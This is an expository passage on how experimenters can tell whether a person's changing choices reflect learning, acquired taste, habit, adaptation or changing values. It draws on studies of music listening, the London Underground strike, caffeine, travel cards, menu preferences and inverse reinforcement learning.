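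Partway through the first 12 rounds, each new track moved a listener's estimate by about 8% of the gap between expectation and experience for pop/rock and for classical and jazz, and by 13% or 14% for the traditional styles. Learning predicts this difference, but the rates come from a model that assumes people learn this way, so they are not an independent test of it. The raw choices are better evidence. In both groups, people concentrated more on particular styles after the first 12 rounds, and this concentration then barely changed.

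Even so, people often passed over the style that the model predicted they would enjoy most, in 44.7% of cases with familiar music and 61.5% with unfamiliar music. Random choice among the four styles would pass over it 75% of the time. The experimenters interpret these departures as exploration, and it makes sense that people would explore more when they know less. However, the model treats exploration as random variation in choice, much like the randomness in Maya's logistic rule, so it can't be used to distinguish curiosity from carelessness or from a change in taste that it doesn't describe.

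Satiation can also complicate a trial. Average ratings fell in the second half of the experiment, from 5.82 to 5.47 for familiar music and from 4.96 to 4.72 for unfamiliar music. A listener who turns to jazz after hearing too much pop may have learned nothing new, and her lasting tastes may not have changed. Similarly, two weeks of smoked tea might put Maya off it until she has had a break.

### The London Underground strike

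Sometimes an outside event forces people to try a new option. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, so many commuters had to find another way to work. Service was back to normal on 7 February. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) reasoned that commuters who didn't then return to their old route had probably found a better one.

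They used travel-card records to follow 18,113 people who commuted every working morning. People change routes for many reasons, so Larcom and colleagues compared commuters whom the strike had disrupted with commuters whom it had not, a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, disrupted commuters) − (after − before, other commuters)

"Before" and "after" are the shares of mornings on which people made their usual journey. It was difficult to decide who had been disrupted, because the records show where people entered and left the network but not where they changed trains. The effect was a fall of 5.7 percentage points when Larcom and colleagues counted everyone who deviated from their usual journey during the strike as disrupted, and 0.9 points when they counted only people whose usual entry or exit station had closed.

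The estimate of how many people had switched comes from 6,946 commuters who had made the same journey every morning before the strike. On 14 February, the last working day in the data, those who had changed their journey during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to be making a different journey from their pre-strike one. The difference was 2.6 points when disruption was defined by station closures, and 1.2 to 2.8 points when it was defined by unusual journey times.

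Larcom and colleagues prefer the 5.4-point estimate because the other definitions leave some disrupted commuters in the comparison group, such as those whose connecting station had closed. But people who changed their routine during the strike may already have been more flexible, and so more likely to change it again. A station closure does not depend on a commuter's temperament, so 2.6 points is the safer estimate, though it is probably too low. All of these figures count people who had left their old route on one particular day, some of whom may not have been using the route they found during the strike.

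There is some direct evidence that the commuters had learned something. The Underground map distorts distances more in some areas than in others, and the strike tended to have a larger effect where the distortion was worse. Disrupted commuters also cut their journey times by about 20 seconds more than other commuters did, on a trip averaging 32 minutes.

Larcom and colleagues doubt that habit explains the result, because two days is a short time to form a habit and many commuters kept trying different routes after the strike before they settled. This is a good argument against the strike having created new habits, but a weaker one against its having broken old ones. A commuter might have known about a better route for years and never considered it until he found his station closed. The result about the map is harder to explain as the breaking of a habit. The records end just over a week after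 the strike, so they can't show whether commuters kept their new routes after that.

### When a trial changes the person

A trial can also change how much of something people consume without teaching them anything new about its taste. *Caffeine increases sugar-sweetened beverage consumption in a free-living population* (Keast, Swinburn and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 99 young adults each received one of two lemon-flavoured soft drinks. The drinks were the same except that one contained caffeine, and a trained panel could not tell them apart. Participants had to drink 600 ml a day for nine days. For the next 28 days they could drink as much or as little as they liked, and the caffeine group drank an average of 419 ml a day, compared with 273 ml in the other group.

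Both groups had learned the same things about the flavour, so flavour can't explain the gap. The caffeine group may also have learned that the drink made them more alert. In that case, they already valued alertness and had found a new source of it. But only about half of them guessed that their drink contained caffeine, so many were probably not reasoning this way. Keast and colleagues suggest that people unconsciously associate a flavour with relief from caffeine withdrawal, which is plausible because their participants were all regular caffeine users.

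Timing would not have revealed the cause. The caffeine group was already drinking significantly more on the first day of free choice, and *Why Do You Drink Caffeine?* describes earlier experiments in which people in caffeine withdrawal came to like a new caffeinated drink after only a few exposures. A new preference can therefore form almost as quickly as a person can discover an existing one. If Maya switched to smoked tea after three cups, she might have discovered that she liked it, or the caffeine might have made her like it.

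### Separating the explanations

An experimenter can learn more by recording Maya's enjoyment as well as her choices, and by watching both for long enough. In simple cases, the explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Enjoyment during the trial | Choices as the trial gets longer | Choices after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Differs from her prediction at once, then stays level | Shift early, then settle | Stay shifted |
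| Acquired taste | Rises with exposure | Keep shifting towards the option | May drift back |
| Habit | Stays level | Keep shifting towards the option | May drift back |
| Satiation | Falls | Shift away from the option | Recover |

One way to use these differences is to vary the length of the trial. In *When Nudges Aren't Enough*, Gravert and Olsson Collentine (2020) did this in southern Sweden by randomly offering people who had recently moved house a free public transport card for either two weeks or four. About six months later, 5.6% of the people with the four-week offer were using the card, compared with 3.8% of those with the standard two-week offer. They attribute the difference to habit.

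But the longer offer also attracted more people. In the four-week group, 44% used the card at least once, compared with 34% in the two-week group. Among those who had used it, 12.8% of the four-week group and 10.9% of the two-week group were still using it after the summer, a gap small enough to be chance. So the overall difference between the groups may have come largely from who accepted the offer rather than from the effect of two more weeks of travel.

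The experiment also had no group without an offer, so it can't show whether the second fortnight had more or less effect than the first. That comparison would help separate learning from habit, but it requires at least three trial lengths, including zero. Even then, an effect that kept growing could be slow learning, since someone may need a month to find out how reliable the buses are.

A second approach is to run the same trial on people who already know the option well. They have little left to learn, so a large shift among them would suggest a cause other than learning. Gravert and Olsson Collentine made a similar comparison by separating people who took at least ten trips in their first week from those who took fewer. Among the lighter users, those with four-week cards took 6.4 more trips after the trial than those with two-week cards. Gravert and Olsson Collentine treat this as clear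 evidence of habit formation, since these people had room to form a new habit.

But people who have room to form a habit often also have the most to learn. In the same analysis, the estimated gain among heavier users was about 11 trips, although this estimate is imprecise, so there is little reason to think the effect was confined to lighter users. A better test would use people who know an option well but are out of the habit of choosing it. If Maya had drunk smoked tea every day for years and then stopped, she would learn little from a fortnight's supply. If she then went back to drinking it daily, habit or a revived taste would explain this better than learning.

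If people predict how much they will enjoy an option before trying it, an experimenter can measure how much the first experience surprised them. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, distinguish predicted utility (how much people think they will enjoy something) from experienced utility (how much they do enjoy it). The Paris experimenters estimated predictions from how often people said they listened to each style, rather than asking for them directly. This is a rough guide, since someone may love classical music and seldom listen to it.

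It would be better to ask Maya how much she expects to enjoy the first cup and the twentieth, and then have her rate each cup as she drinks it. If the first cup is far better than she predicted and the ratings then stay level, she has probably learned something about her tastes. If the first cup is as she predicted and the ratings climb, she is probably acquiring a taste. If she also predicted the climb correctly, learning would be a poor explanation for her switch, because the later cups taught her nothing about how her tastes would change.

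Ratings have weaknesses too. Maya might start to use the scale differently and give an 8 to a pleasure she would once have rated 6. Ratings can also fail to reflect a change in behaviour. In the soft-drink experiment, participants' liking for their drink did not rise significantly over time and did not correlate with how much they drank.

The last remedy is to follow people after the exposure ends. What Maya has learned about her tastes should survive a month without smoked tea, unless she forgets it, but a habit may not. The follow-up is informative only if her circumstances are the same as before the trial. Use of the Swedish travel cards fell sharply when the free period ended, but people then had to pay, so the drop is weak evidence that habits faded.

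Circumstances can also keep a behaviour going. *A new equilibrium* (2025) finds that the effects of COVID-19 lockdowns on working from home outlasted the restrictions because both employers and employees had adapted. An employee who still works at home may have discovered that she likes it, but her employer may also have changed its expectations.

For Maya, the experimenter could take the smoked tea away for a month and then sell it to her at its normal price, alongside her usual drinks. If she returned to it at once, habit would be a less likely explanation. Learning and a lasting acquired taste would both predict that choice, so her ratings of the first few cups would be the best evidence for telling them apart.

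## Offering options the person would not normally face

If Maya returned to smoked tea when it went back on sale, her liking for it would have survived a month's gap. An experimenter can similarly study a change that began when an option disappeared, by removing the suspected cause, restoring the option, and seeing whether the person's old choices return. The restored option is counterfactual, meaning the person would not have faced it without the probe. Other counterfactual options let people decide in advance what they will be able to choose from later, or change what their actions lead to.

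### Giving back an option that was lost

In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares that they are too green. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter first published in 1983, uses the fable to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Elster uses these preferences to criticize utilitarianism. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them, but a utilitarian has to say that he loses nothing by being excluded from them if he doesn't want them.

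A fox may refuse grapes because it cannot reach them or because it has eaten them and disliked them. Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by whether the change in preference reverses. Once the constraint is gone and the old options return, someone who adapted should go back to her old preference, while someone who learned from experience should keep her new one because she still knows what she learned.

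Suppose Maya drank tea on 20% of days until the office coffee machine broke in February. She now has to walk to a café for coffee, so she drinks tea on 80% of days and says she has gone off coffee. In June the office installs an identical machine. If she learned during those months that she sleeps better without coffee, she should stay at 80%. If she had talked herself out of wanting something she couldn't easily have, she should drift back towards 20%.

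Other explanations make the same predictions. Maya would also stay at 80% if her values had changed for good. Logan and Rhode (2008) argue in *Moveable Feasts* that people's apparent tastes can be the lasting result of choices that made sense at prices in the distant past. If so, an adaptation can outlast its cause. Maya would also go back to 20% if she had learned that coffee cost her sleep and then forgotten it. Asking her, just before the new machine arrives, what she thinks coffee does to her would show whether she had forgotten.

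She might also go back to coffee because she preferred it all along and just disliked the walk. To rule this out, the experimenter has to ask her, while the machine is still broken, which drink she would pick if both were in the kitchen. If she says coffee, only her circumstances have changed. If she sincerely says tea, and then returns to coffee a few weeks after the machine is fixed, adaptation is a good explanation.

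Even then, the person may have adapted a belief rather than a preference. La Fontaine's fox says that these grapes aren't ripe, not that he no longer cares for ripe grapes. Elster opens the chapter with the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if it didn't depend on an illusion about the grapes. In the terms used here, the fox's reward function hasn't changed, but he has acquired a false belief without any evidence. Maya may similarly have persuaded herself that the office coffee was always bitter, so the experimenter should ask her how she expects it to taste as well as whether she wants it.

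The timing of the reversal can also help show its cause. On Elster's account, the fox's attitude comes from his conviction that he will never get the grapes, so a credible promise of grapes might be enough to change it. If Maya warms to coffee when she hears that a new machine is coming, before she has drunk any, tasting it again can't be the reason.

The London Underground strike was a large-scale restoration test, because every closed station reopened afterwards. If disrupted commuters had only adapted to the closures, they should have returned to their old routes at the same rate as other commuters stayed on theirs. Larcom and colleagues found that fewer of them returned than this, which counts against pure adaptation. They describe one commuter who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf and tried starting from Elverson Road during the strike. Afterwards this commuter alternated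 between the two stations before settling on Elverson Road, apparently to compare them, which someone who had only adapted to the closure would have had no reason to do.

The strike also shows why a restoration test needs a comparison group. The estimates of switching come from commuters who had never varied their journey before the strike. They could only become less regular, and some would have done so without a strike. The many commuters who went back to their old journey are not evidence of adaptation either. They had taken a detour because they had to, and there is no sign that they ever came to prefer it.

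### Asking people to choose their future options

A restoration offer comes after a change, but an experimenter who meets the person earlier can ask what she expects to choose later. Her answer is useful because ordinary purchases are poor evidence about changing tastes. Donaldson and Selden (1981) showed in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes* that observed demand cannot confirm or refute the general hypothesis that tastes change, unless the observer first rules out many of the preferences people might have.

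Choices between menus can reveal more. A menu is the set of options from which someone will choose later, and people can prefer one menu to another. Suppose the office manager asks Maya in January whether to stock coffee, tea or both for her in June. To keep the sums simple, assume that in June she will always take the drink she then thinks is better, without the random errors of the logistic rule. Count the value of tea as zero, and suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will want tea by June. How she values the menus depends on why she might want it:

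| What Maya expects | Coffee only | Tea only | Both | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To learn whether coffee costs her sleep | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | Both |
| To start caring about sleep, which she rejects | 1.39 | 0 | 0.70 | Coffee only |
| To start caring about sleep, which she accepts | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | Both |

If she expects to learn, she already values her sleep and expects to find out by June whether coffee harms it. Coffee is equally likely to turn out 1.39 better or 1.39 worse than tea, so on average the two are worth the same. Having both in the kitchen lets her drink coffee if it turns out better and tea if it turns out worse, which is worth half of 1.39, or about 0.70, more than having only one. She should be willing to give up anything less than that to keep both available.

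Now suppose she knows that coffee costs her sleep and doesn't care, but fears that her health-conscious colleagues will make her care by June. She thinks this would be a change for the worse. By her present values, coffee is worth 1.39 either way, and if both drinks are available, there is a 50% chance that she will lose that value by choosing tea. She should pay up to 0.70 to have the manager stock only coffee.

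But she may think that if she comes to care about sleep, she ought to get what she then wants. In that case she will judge each June drink by the values she expects to have in June, and will value it exactly as she would if she expected to learn. Paying to remove an option is therefore evidence that someone expects a change she rejects, but keeping both options doesn't distinguish learning from a change she accepts.

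This ambiguity is part of the theory of flexibility itself. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, traces that theory to David Kreps, who in 1979 showed how to infer a person's uncertainty from her preferences over menus. If she strictly prefers a menu to every smaller menu contained in it, she chooses as though she doesn't yet know how she will rank the options. In a later version of the theory, which uses numerical values,

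value of a menu = sum over possible future rankings of: probability of the ranking × value of the menu's best option under it

Using the formula doesn't require observing or even naming the events that would produce each ranking. For the same reason, the formula can't show whether Maya will discover that a ranking was hers all along or will acquire it in the spring. Kreps's version also allowed more than one set of possible rankings to explain the same menu choices. Dekel and colleagues largely fixed this problem in 2001 by letting menus contain lotteries, but their result doesn't show where the rankings come from either.

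In the standard account of commitment, by contrast, a person predicts what her later self would choose from each menu, then picks the menu whose predicted outcome is best by her present values. Economists call this strategy consistent planning, after Robert Strotz. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2005) sets out what a person's preferences between decision problems must be like if she follows it. Maya reasons this way when she has the manager leave out the tea.

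People can also commit to avoid the effort of resisting temptation. In a separate model by the same two economists, this effort means that an option can make a person worse off even if they never take it. Someone who keeps biscuits out of the house may fully expect to resist them and just dislike the struggle. An experimenter can check by sometimes leaving the biscuits there despite the person's request to remove them. People who expected to give in should often eat them, while people who wanted to avoid the struggle should usually resist.

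*On the identification of changing tastes* (Mihm and Ozbek, 2019) proposes a way to work out how a person expects her preferences to change, whether through habit, present bias or something else. The method assumes that some rankings usually stay the same when tastes change. Maya may switch from coffee to tea, for instance, but she will probably always prefer a fresh cup to a stale cup of the same drink. The researcher can measure the expected change against stable comparisons like this.

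All of these methods measure what people expect, which may not be what happens. If Maya doesn't expect her colleagues to influence her, she won't pay to keep tea out of the kitchen, however much she would object to the change. The experimenter also has to ask before the change happens.

### Choosing an option for what it teaches

Cooke's own model comes closer to isolating learning, because people in it learn about their tastes only by consuming things. He studies choices between pairs, each with something to consume today and a menu for tomorrow. His example is a commuter who knows how much she likes the bus but has never used Uber, which has just arrived in her city. She thinks the bus is probably better.

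A person's demand for flexibility depends on what she can learn from today's ride. If she takes the bus, she will learn nothing, so she doesn't mind committing to the bus tomorrow, perhaps by buying a monthly pass. If she takes an Uber, she wants both the bus and Uber available tomorrow in case she enjoys the ride. She may also want both after a ride with Lyft, a similar company, because liking Lyft would suggest that she would like Uber.

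In simplified form, Cooke's model is

value of a pair = expected enjoyment today + δ × expected enjoyment of tomorrow's choice, given what today teaches

where δ is the weight she puts on tomorrow. Suppose δ is 1, the bus is worth 6 and an Uber ride is equally likely to be worth 2 or 9, for an average of 5.5. If she is going to walk to work tomorrow whatever happens, she should take the bus today, because 6 is more than 5.5. If she will choose between the bus and Uber tomorrow, taking the bus on both days is worth 12. Taking an Uber today is worth 5.5 plus tomorrow's choice. She will have learned by then which she prefers, so tomorrow is worth 9 or 6 with equal probability, or 7.5 on average. The total is 13, so she should take the Uber.

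In Cooke's story, a commuter takes the bus to work because she is about to start a new job within walking distance. At work she finds out that she will stay in her current job for a few more weeks, so she takes an Uber home. Uber is now worth trying because she has more commutes on which to use what she learns from the ride. A researcher who infers preferences directly from choices would conclude that she preferred the bus in the morning and Uber in the evening, even though her values had not changed and she had not yet learned anything about Uber when she chose it.

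Cooke defines experimentation by how a person's choice today depends on the options she will have tomorrow. She is experimenting if she picks the bus over Uber when only one of them will be available tomorrow, whichever it is, but picks Uber over the bus when she will be able to choose between them tomorrow. In his model, anyone who does this must think that either could turn out to be better. But a person who thinks this may still not experiment, because trying Uber may not be worth it to her.

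This test doesn't require anyone to choose a menu, so it is easier to use outside a laboratory. Cooke imagines a doctor with two depressed patients with identical symptoms. One will come back regularly and the other probably won't. If the doctor prescribes them different antidepressants, he may be giving the returning patient a drug that has a lower expected benefit but will let him learn more about which treatment suits that patient.

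An experimenter could do something similar with Maya when she starts buying smoked tea. On some days, chosen at random, the shop could truthfully tell her that this is the last day it will stock the tea. This gives her less reason to buy it if she has been trying to find out whether she likes it, but just as much reason if she buys it out of habit or because she has acquired a taste for it. The test isn't perfect, since some people want a thing more when it is about to become unavailable.

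Cooke also shows how to measure what someone thinks she might discover. Put all values on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose Maya thinks that smoked tea is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.7 to her. She will try it today, and tomorrow she can have either another cup or a sure reward worth β. The value she puts on having this choice is

- 0.5 if β is 0.3 or less, because she will take the tea whatever she finds out
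- 0.35 + 0.5β if β is between 0.3 and 0.7, because she will take the tea only if it turns out to be worth 0.7
- β if β is 0.7 or more, because she will take the sure reward

A graph of these values against β bends at 0.3 and 0.7, the two values Maya thinks smoked tea might have. The slope between the bends is 0.5, the probability she gives to the lower value. The experimenter can find the whole curve by offering her different sure rewards. If Maya later treats smoked tea as worth 0.9, which is more than she thought possible, a change in her preferences becomes more plausible, although she may just have failed to imagine how good the tea could be.

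The model assumes that consuming something never changes a person's tastes, and Cooke says that habits and a liking for variety don't fit this assumption. The assumption suggests a further probe, in which tomorrow's menu contains only smoked tea. Information about the tea can't help her choose from that menu, so a learner should value the menu equally whether or not she drinks smoked tea today. Someone who expects every cup to make her fonder of it should value tomorrow's cup more if she has one today, even if she welcomes the change. The probe would separate learning from an acquired taste that she expects. It wouldn't detect a change that she thinks equally likely to go either way, or one that will happen whatever she drinks.

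A broader model could include both learning and changing tastes, but it would be harder to identify from people's choices. Cooke describes one such model, by Ke (2013), in which today's consumption can directly alter later preferences. As in Kreps's theory, more than one set of possible rankings can fit the same choices.

### Changing what actions lead to

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have gone further and let the experimenter redesign the world in which someone acts. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which is on the way. Watching it for longer in the same maze won't show which is true. But the experimenter can move the walls so that x is at least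 eleven steps away and y is at most four. If the agent then goes to y, the experimenter learns that y is rewarding and something about how it compares with x.

The formal setting has d states, the situations the agent can be in, such as the squares of the maze. The reward function R gives each state a number. An environment specifies which actions are available, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how heavily the agent discounts the future. In an experiment, the researcher picks an environment and observes what the agent does in every state.

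No experiment can reveal the units or the zero point of R, because doubling all the rewards or adding five to each would not change any choice. Amin and Singh therefore rescale R so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, which turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They also exclude agents that are indifferent between all states, since such an agent could do anything.

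They prove that an experimenter who can choose any environment can find every rescaled reward to within ε using O(log(d/ε)) experiments, which means that the number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of d/ε. Suppose the states are eight drinks, and Maya will have the one she ends up with every afternoon from then on. The procedure has three steps:

1. Pair the drinks and let her keep one or switch to the other. The four winners meet in the next experiment and the two remaining winners in the one after, so three experiments find her favourite.
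2. Find her least favourite in the same way, with three more.
3. For each of the other six, offer a choice between that drink for certain and a lottery ticket that pays either her favourite or her least favourite. If she prefers the drink, improve the odds on the ticket next time, and if she prefers the ticket, worsen them. The odds at which she is indifferent give the drink's value.

Each experiment in step 3 halves the range of possible values for each drink. After four, the midpoint of the range is within 0.05 of the true value, so ten experiments in total are enough for eight drinks, and 24 are enough for 1,024 drinks.

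The logarithm applies to the number of environments, and one environment can include a question about every drink, so the procedure would be harder with a person than the logarithm suggests. Ten experiments on eight drinks require 38 answers, and 24 experiments on 1,024 drinks require more than 6,000. The proof also assumes that the agent always acts optimally, which is how it avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from her way of pursuing them.

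Real experimenters can't create every environment they might want, so Amin and Singh also studied the case where the experimenter has to pick from a limited set. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that would rule out the most reward functions if the agent responded in the least informative way. They tested it in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the best square was worth 10, five others were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy algorithm's largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.

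Two environments can be enough to identify the reward function if the agent's choices are partly random, as in the logistic rule, because the frequency of each choice then shows how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition. Behaviour in one environment leaves d numbers undetermined, the long-run values of the d states. Two environments leave 2d, but because both share a reward function, the observed behaviour also gives equations linking these numbers. If 2d − 1 of the equations are independent, they determine the reward function up to an added constant.

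Rolland and colleagues also prove that if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, no number of environments can identify the reward function. For example, Maya can't affect the weather, so her choices needn't reveal how much better a sunny afternoon is for her than a wet one. Amin and Singh's proof avoids this problem by letting the experimenter put the weather under Maya's control.

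In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) instead choose the environment in which acting on their current beliefs about the rewards would do worst compared with acting on the true rewards. In one example, a person walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding squares of lava. Three mazes, each designed after seeing what the person did in the last, were enough to locate all the goals and most of the lava. This method does not try to learn rewards that could never affect what anyone should do in the available environments. That is sensible for training a robot, but a researcher who wants to know whether someone's values have changed may care about those rewards.

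### When the reward function moves between experiments

All of this work assumes that the reward function stays the same throughout. After each experiment, Amin and Singh find the set of reward functions that would make the observed behaviour optimal, then keep only the functions that appear in every set. This step is valid only if the person had the same reward function in every experiment.

Suppose rooibos is worth 0.4 to Maya on the rescaled measure. The experimenter offers her a ticket with a 50% chance of her favourite drink, and she prefers the ticket, so the procedure rules out every value above 0.5. Then her value for rooibos rises to 0.9. When the experimenter offers tickets with chances of 25%, 37.5% and 43.75%, she chooses the rooibos each time. The procedure puts its value between 0.4375 and 0.5 and reports the midpoint, about 0.47, which matches neither her old value nor her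 new one. Her answers are consistent with one another, so the experimenter cannot detect the change from them.

The procedure would make the same mistake whether Maya had acquired a taste for rooibos or had discovered that she liked it all along. If she had discovered it, R is fixed, but her early choices are optimal for her estimate of R, and the proof requires choices that are optimal for R itself. Someone who is still learning may also choose an option in order to learn from it, like the commuter who tried Uber, and the procedure would count that choice as evidence that she likes the option.

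Redesigning the environment can make a person's ignorance look like a preference. A person in a new maze may take a long route because she hasn't found the short one, and an experimenter who assumes she knows the maze may conclude that she enjoys something along the way. Letting her explore each maze before recording what she does would help, though exploring might also teach her about the rewards.

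A simple safeguard is to return to the same environment at intervals. If Maya's values and beliefs were both fixed, she should make the same choice each time, apart from the ordinary inconsistency of repeated choices. But if the experimenter offered her the 50% ticket again at the end, she would choose the rooibos, which would clearly contradict her first answer. The experimenter could then analyse the experiments before and after the change separately and get a reward function for each period, instead of one that blends the two.

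The contradiction shows that something changed, but not whether Maya learned something or came to want something else. As with a trial, familiarity can reduce this ambiguity. The experimenter can use an environment that Maya knew thoroughly at the start, including how it works and what it offers.

The algorithms described above would not schedule these repeats. If the reward function is fixed, an agent can repeat its earlier behavior in a familiar maze, which rules out nothing new, so Amin and Singh's greedy rule scores a repeated maze zero. In the example with three goals, someone who faced the same maze every time would keep walking to the nearest goal, and the experimenter would never find the other two. But if she walked past the nearest goal to reach another on her fifth visit, the experimenter would know that her beliefs or her values had changed.

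## Repeating earlier choices

People contradict their earlier answers even when nothing about them has changed, so an experimenter who repeats a choice needs to know how many contradictions to expect. The experimenter can estimate this by asking the same question twice in one session, when the person has had no chance to learn anything and little reason to want anything new. The share of answers that differ is the repeat error rate. Contradictions over a longer interval are evidence of learning or preference change only to the extent that they exceed this rate.

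Suppose an experimenter asks office workers to choose between pairs of drinks, repeats the pairs later in the same session, and repeats them again a week later. Within the session, 10% of answers flip. Between the sessions, 18% do. Let c be the fraction of cases in which someone's ranking of two drinks really reversed during the week. Where the ranking stayed the same, the two answers should still differ 10% of the time. Where it reversed, they should differ unless an error hides the reversal, which also happens 10% of the time. Therefore

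0.18 = 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c)

and c is 10%. Subtracting one rate from the other would give 8%, which is too low because errors hide some of the real changes.

On the same figures, a single flip is as likely to come from a slip as from a real reversal. Real reversals produce flips in 0.9 × 10% = 9% of cases, half of the 18% that flipped. If an experimenter asked the people who flipped why they had changed their minds, about half would be explaining a slip.

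The calculation assumes that errors are as common and as independent a few minutes apart as they are a week apart. This assumption fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, because the flips within a session then understate how error-prone they are. If 15% of answers would have flipped had everyone forgotten their first answer, c would be only about 4%.

Moods have a similar effect. Someone who is hungry throughout one session but not the next may answer consistently within each session but differently across the two, and the difference counts as a real reversal in the equation. More sessions help distinguish passing moods from gradual change. If moods come and go, answers from weeks one and four should differ no more often than answers from weeks one and two, whereas a gradual change would make answers differ more often as the gap between sessions widens.

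The equation also treats all pairs as equally error-prone. Suppose nobody flips on half of the pairs, and the other half have a repeat error rate of 20%. The averages could still be 10% and 18%, but all the flips would come from the hard pairs. The equation would give a c of 27% for those pairs, or 13% overall.

Even an accurate c measures only how many rankings reversed, not why. The workers whose rankings reversed may have read about caffeine, discovered a tea they liked, or come to care more about their sleep.

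### Repeated judgements about kidney patients

Keswani and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used repeated choices to study moral judgements. They showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. Each description covered eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of child dependants and past violent crimes. A session contained 60 pairs. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new random order each time so that people would not recognise them. Participants could complete up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. The analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

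On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The corresponding flip rates are higher. If someone gives her less common answer 20% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will differ about 32% of the time. The figures also pool repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so they can't be used directly in the equation for c.

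Answers were less stable on difficult pairs, where a model of the participant's other answers rated the two patients almost equally. They were also less stable among people who weighed many features. Keswani and colleagues take these links as a sign that the instability is not just noise. But the logistic choice rule predicts the link with difficulty even when values are fixed, since a random error changes a choice more easily when the options are close.

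Timing provides better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and checked how often the models agreed about new pairs. Agreement was lower for sessions further apart. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but there is no obvious reason for fitting errors to grow with the gap.

They then split the participants at the median on both measures of stability, which gave four groups:

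| Participants | Repeated answers | Models from different sessions | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | Stable | Stable | Relied on fewer features |
| 49 | Stable | Unstable | Relied on fewer features, after starting with more |
| 55 | Unstable | Stable | Kept using many features, with little change |
| 153 | Unstable | Unstable | Kept using many features, with shifting weights |

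A median split puts half of the participants in the unstable group no matter how stable people are overall, so the group sizes give little evidence of how common change is. The patterns are also ambiguous. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been getting tired or may have worked out what mattered most to them. Shifting weights could reflect changing values or careless answers. The measure of these shifts is a running total across sessions, so it would rise even for someone who answered at random.

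Some further evidence suggests that the 153 people in the last group really changed. When the researchers trained a model on one session of their answers, it usually got worse at predicting later answers as more questions went by, whereas pure noise would have made it equally inaccurate throughout. Still, Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell why a particular person changed from choices alone, even over several sessions, and need to collect people's reasons as well.

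### What learning rules out

Some patterns of repeated choice are still hard to explain as learning, because nobody can rationally expect new information to move her beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that coffee worsens her sleep, and plans to test this by giving it up for a week. She thinks she is equally likely to end the week at 80% or 20%. These average to 50%, her current belief. If they averaged to 65%, she would already have reason to believe 65%.

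The same is true of how good Maya expects a drink to be for her. Today's expected value equals the average of tomorrow's possible expected values. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Values themselves can change in a predictable direction. For example, Maya may be fairly sure today that she will care more about sleep once she has a baby.

*Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) works out what this implies for choices. In its general model, a person always picks the option with the highest utility for her at the time. Her utilities can change between periods, and an observer sees only her choices. Learning about a fixed taste is a special case in which her utility for an option is her current estimate of how much she likes it.

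Learning and changing tastes can lead to different choices made in advance. Suppose Maya has to order her drinks for June and July today, and she expects tea to be worth 5 to her each month and coffee 4. If she is only learning, she expects her July estimates to average 5 and 4 too, so ordering tea for both months is worth 10, while ordering tea for June and coffee for July is worth 9. A learner should never commit to a mixed order if she could order either drink for both months. But if Maya expects her tastes to change so that coffee will be worth 7 to her in July, the mixed order is worth 12 and is her best choice.

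This test has two weaknesses. The model leaves out boredom, so someone who likes variety may order a mixture even though her values are fixed. More seriously, the test detects a change only if the person expects it to go in a particular direction. If Maya's tastes change at random, and are as likely to move towards coffee as towards tea, her expected values for July equal her values today, and her choices will fit the learning model perfectly.

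The other implications concern people who simply choose again each day. If they are learning about fixed tastes, at least some of those who chose tea over coffee yesterday must choose tea again today. Frick and colleagues call this consumption inertia. If all of them were certain to switch, they would have expected the new information to favour coffee and would have chosen coffee yesterday.

Tastes that change but tend to persist produce a different pattern, consumption persistence. People who chose tea yesterday are then at least as likely to choose tea today as people who chose coffee yesterday. Neither pattern implies the other, as two imaginary offices show:

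| | Yesterday's tea drinkers who choose tea today | Yesterday's coffee drinkers who choose tea today | Inertia? | Persistence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 10% | 90% | Yes | No |
| Office B | 0% | 0% | No | Yes |

Frequent switching is not evidence against learning. Almost everyone in Office A switches, yet they could all be learning about fixed tastes. Suppose each tea drinker has a 10% chance of finding out that tea is better for her by 2.8, and a 90% chance of finding out that coffee is better by 0.2. On average, she expects tea to be better by 0.1, so choosing tea was sensible, but nine in ten tea drinkers will switch. The same reasoning applies to the coffee drinkers, with the drinks swapped.

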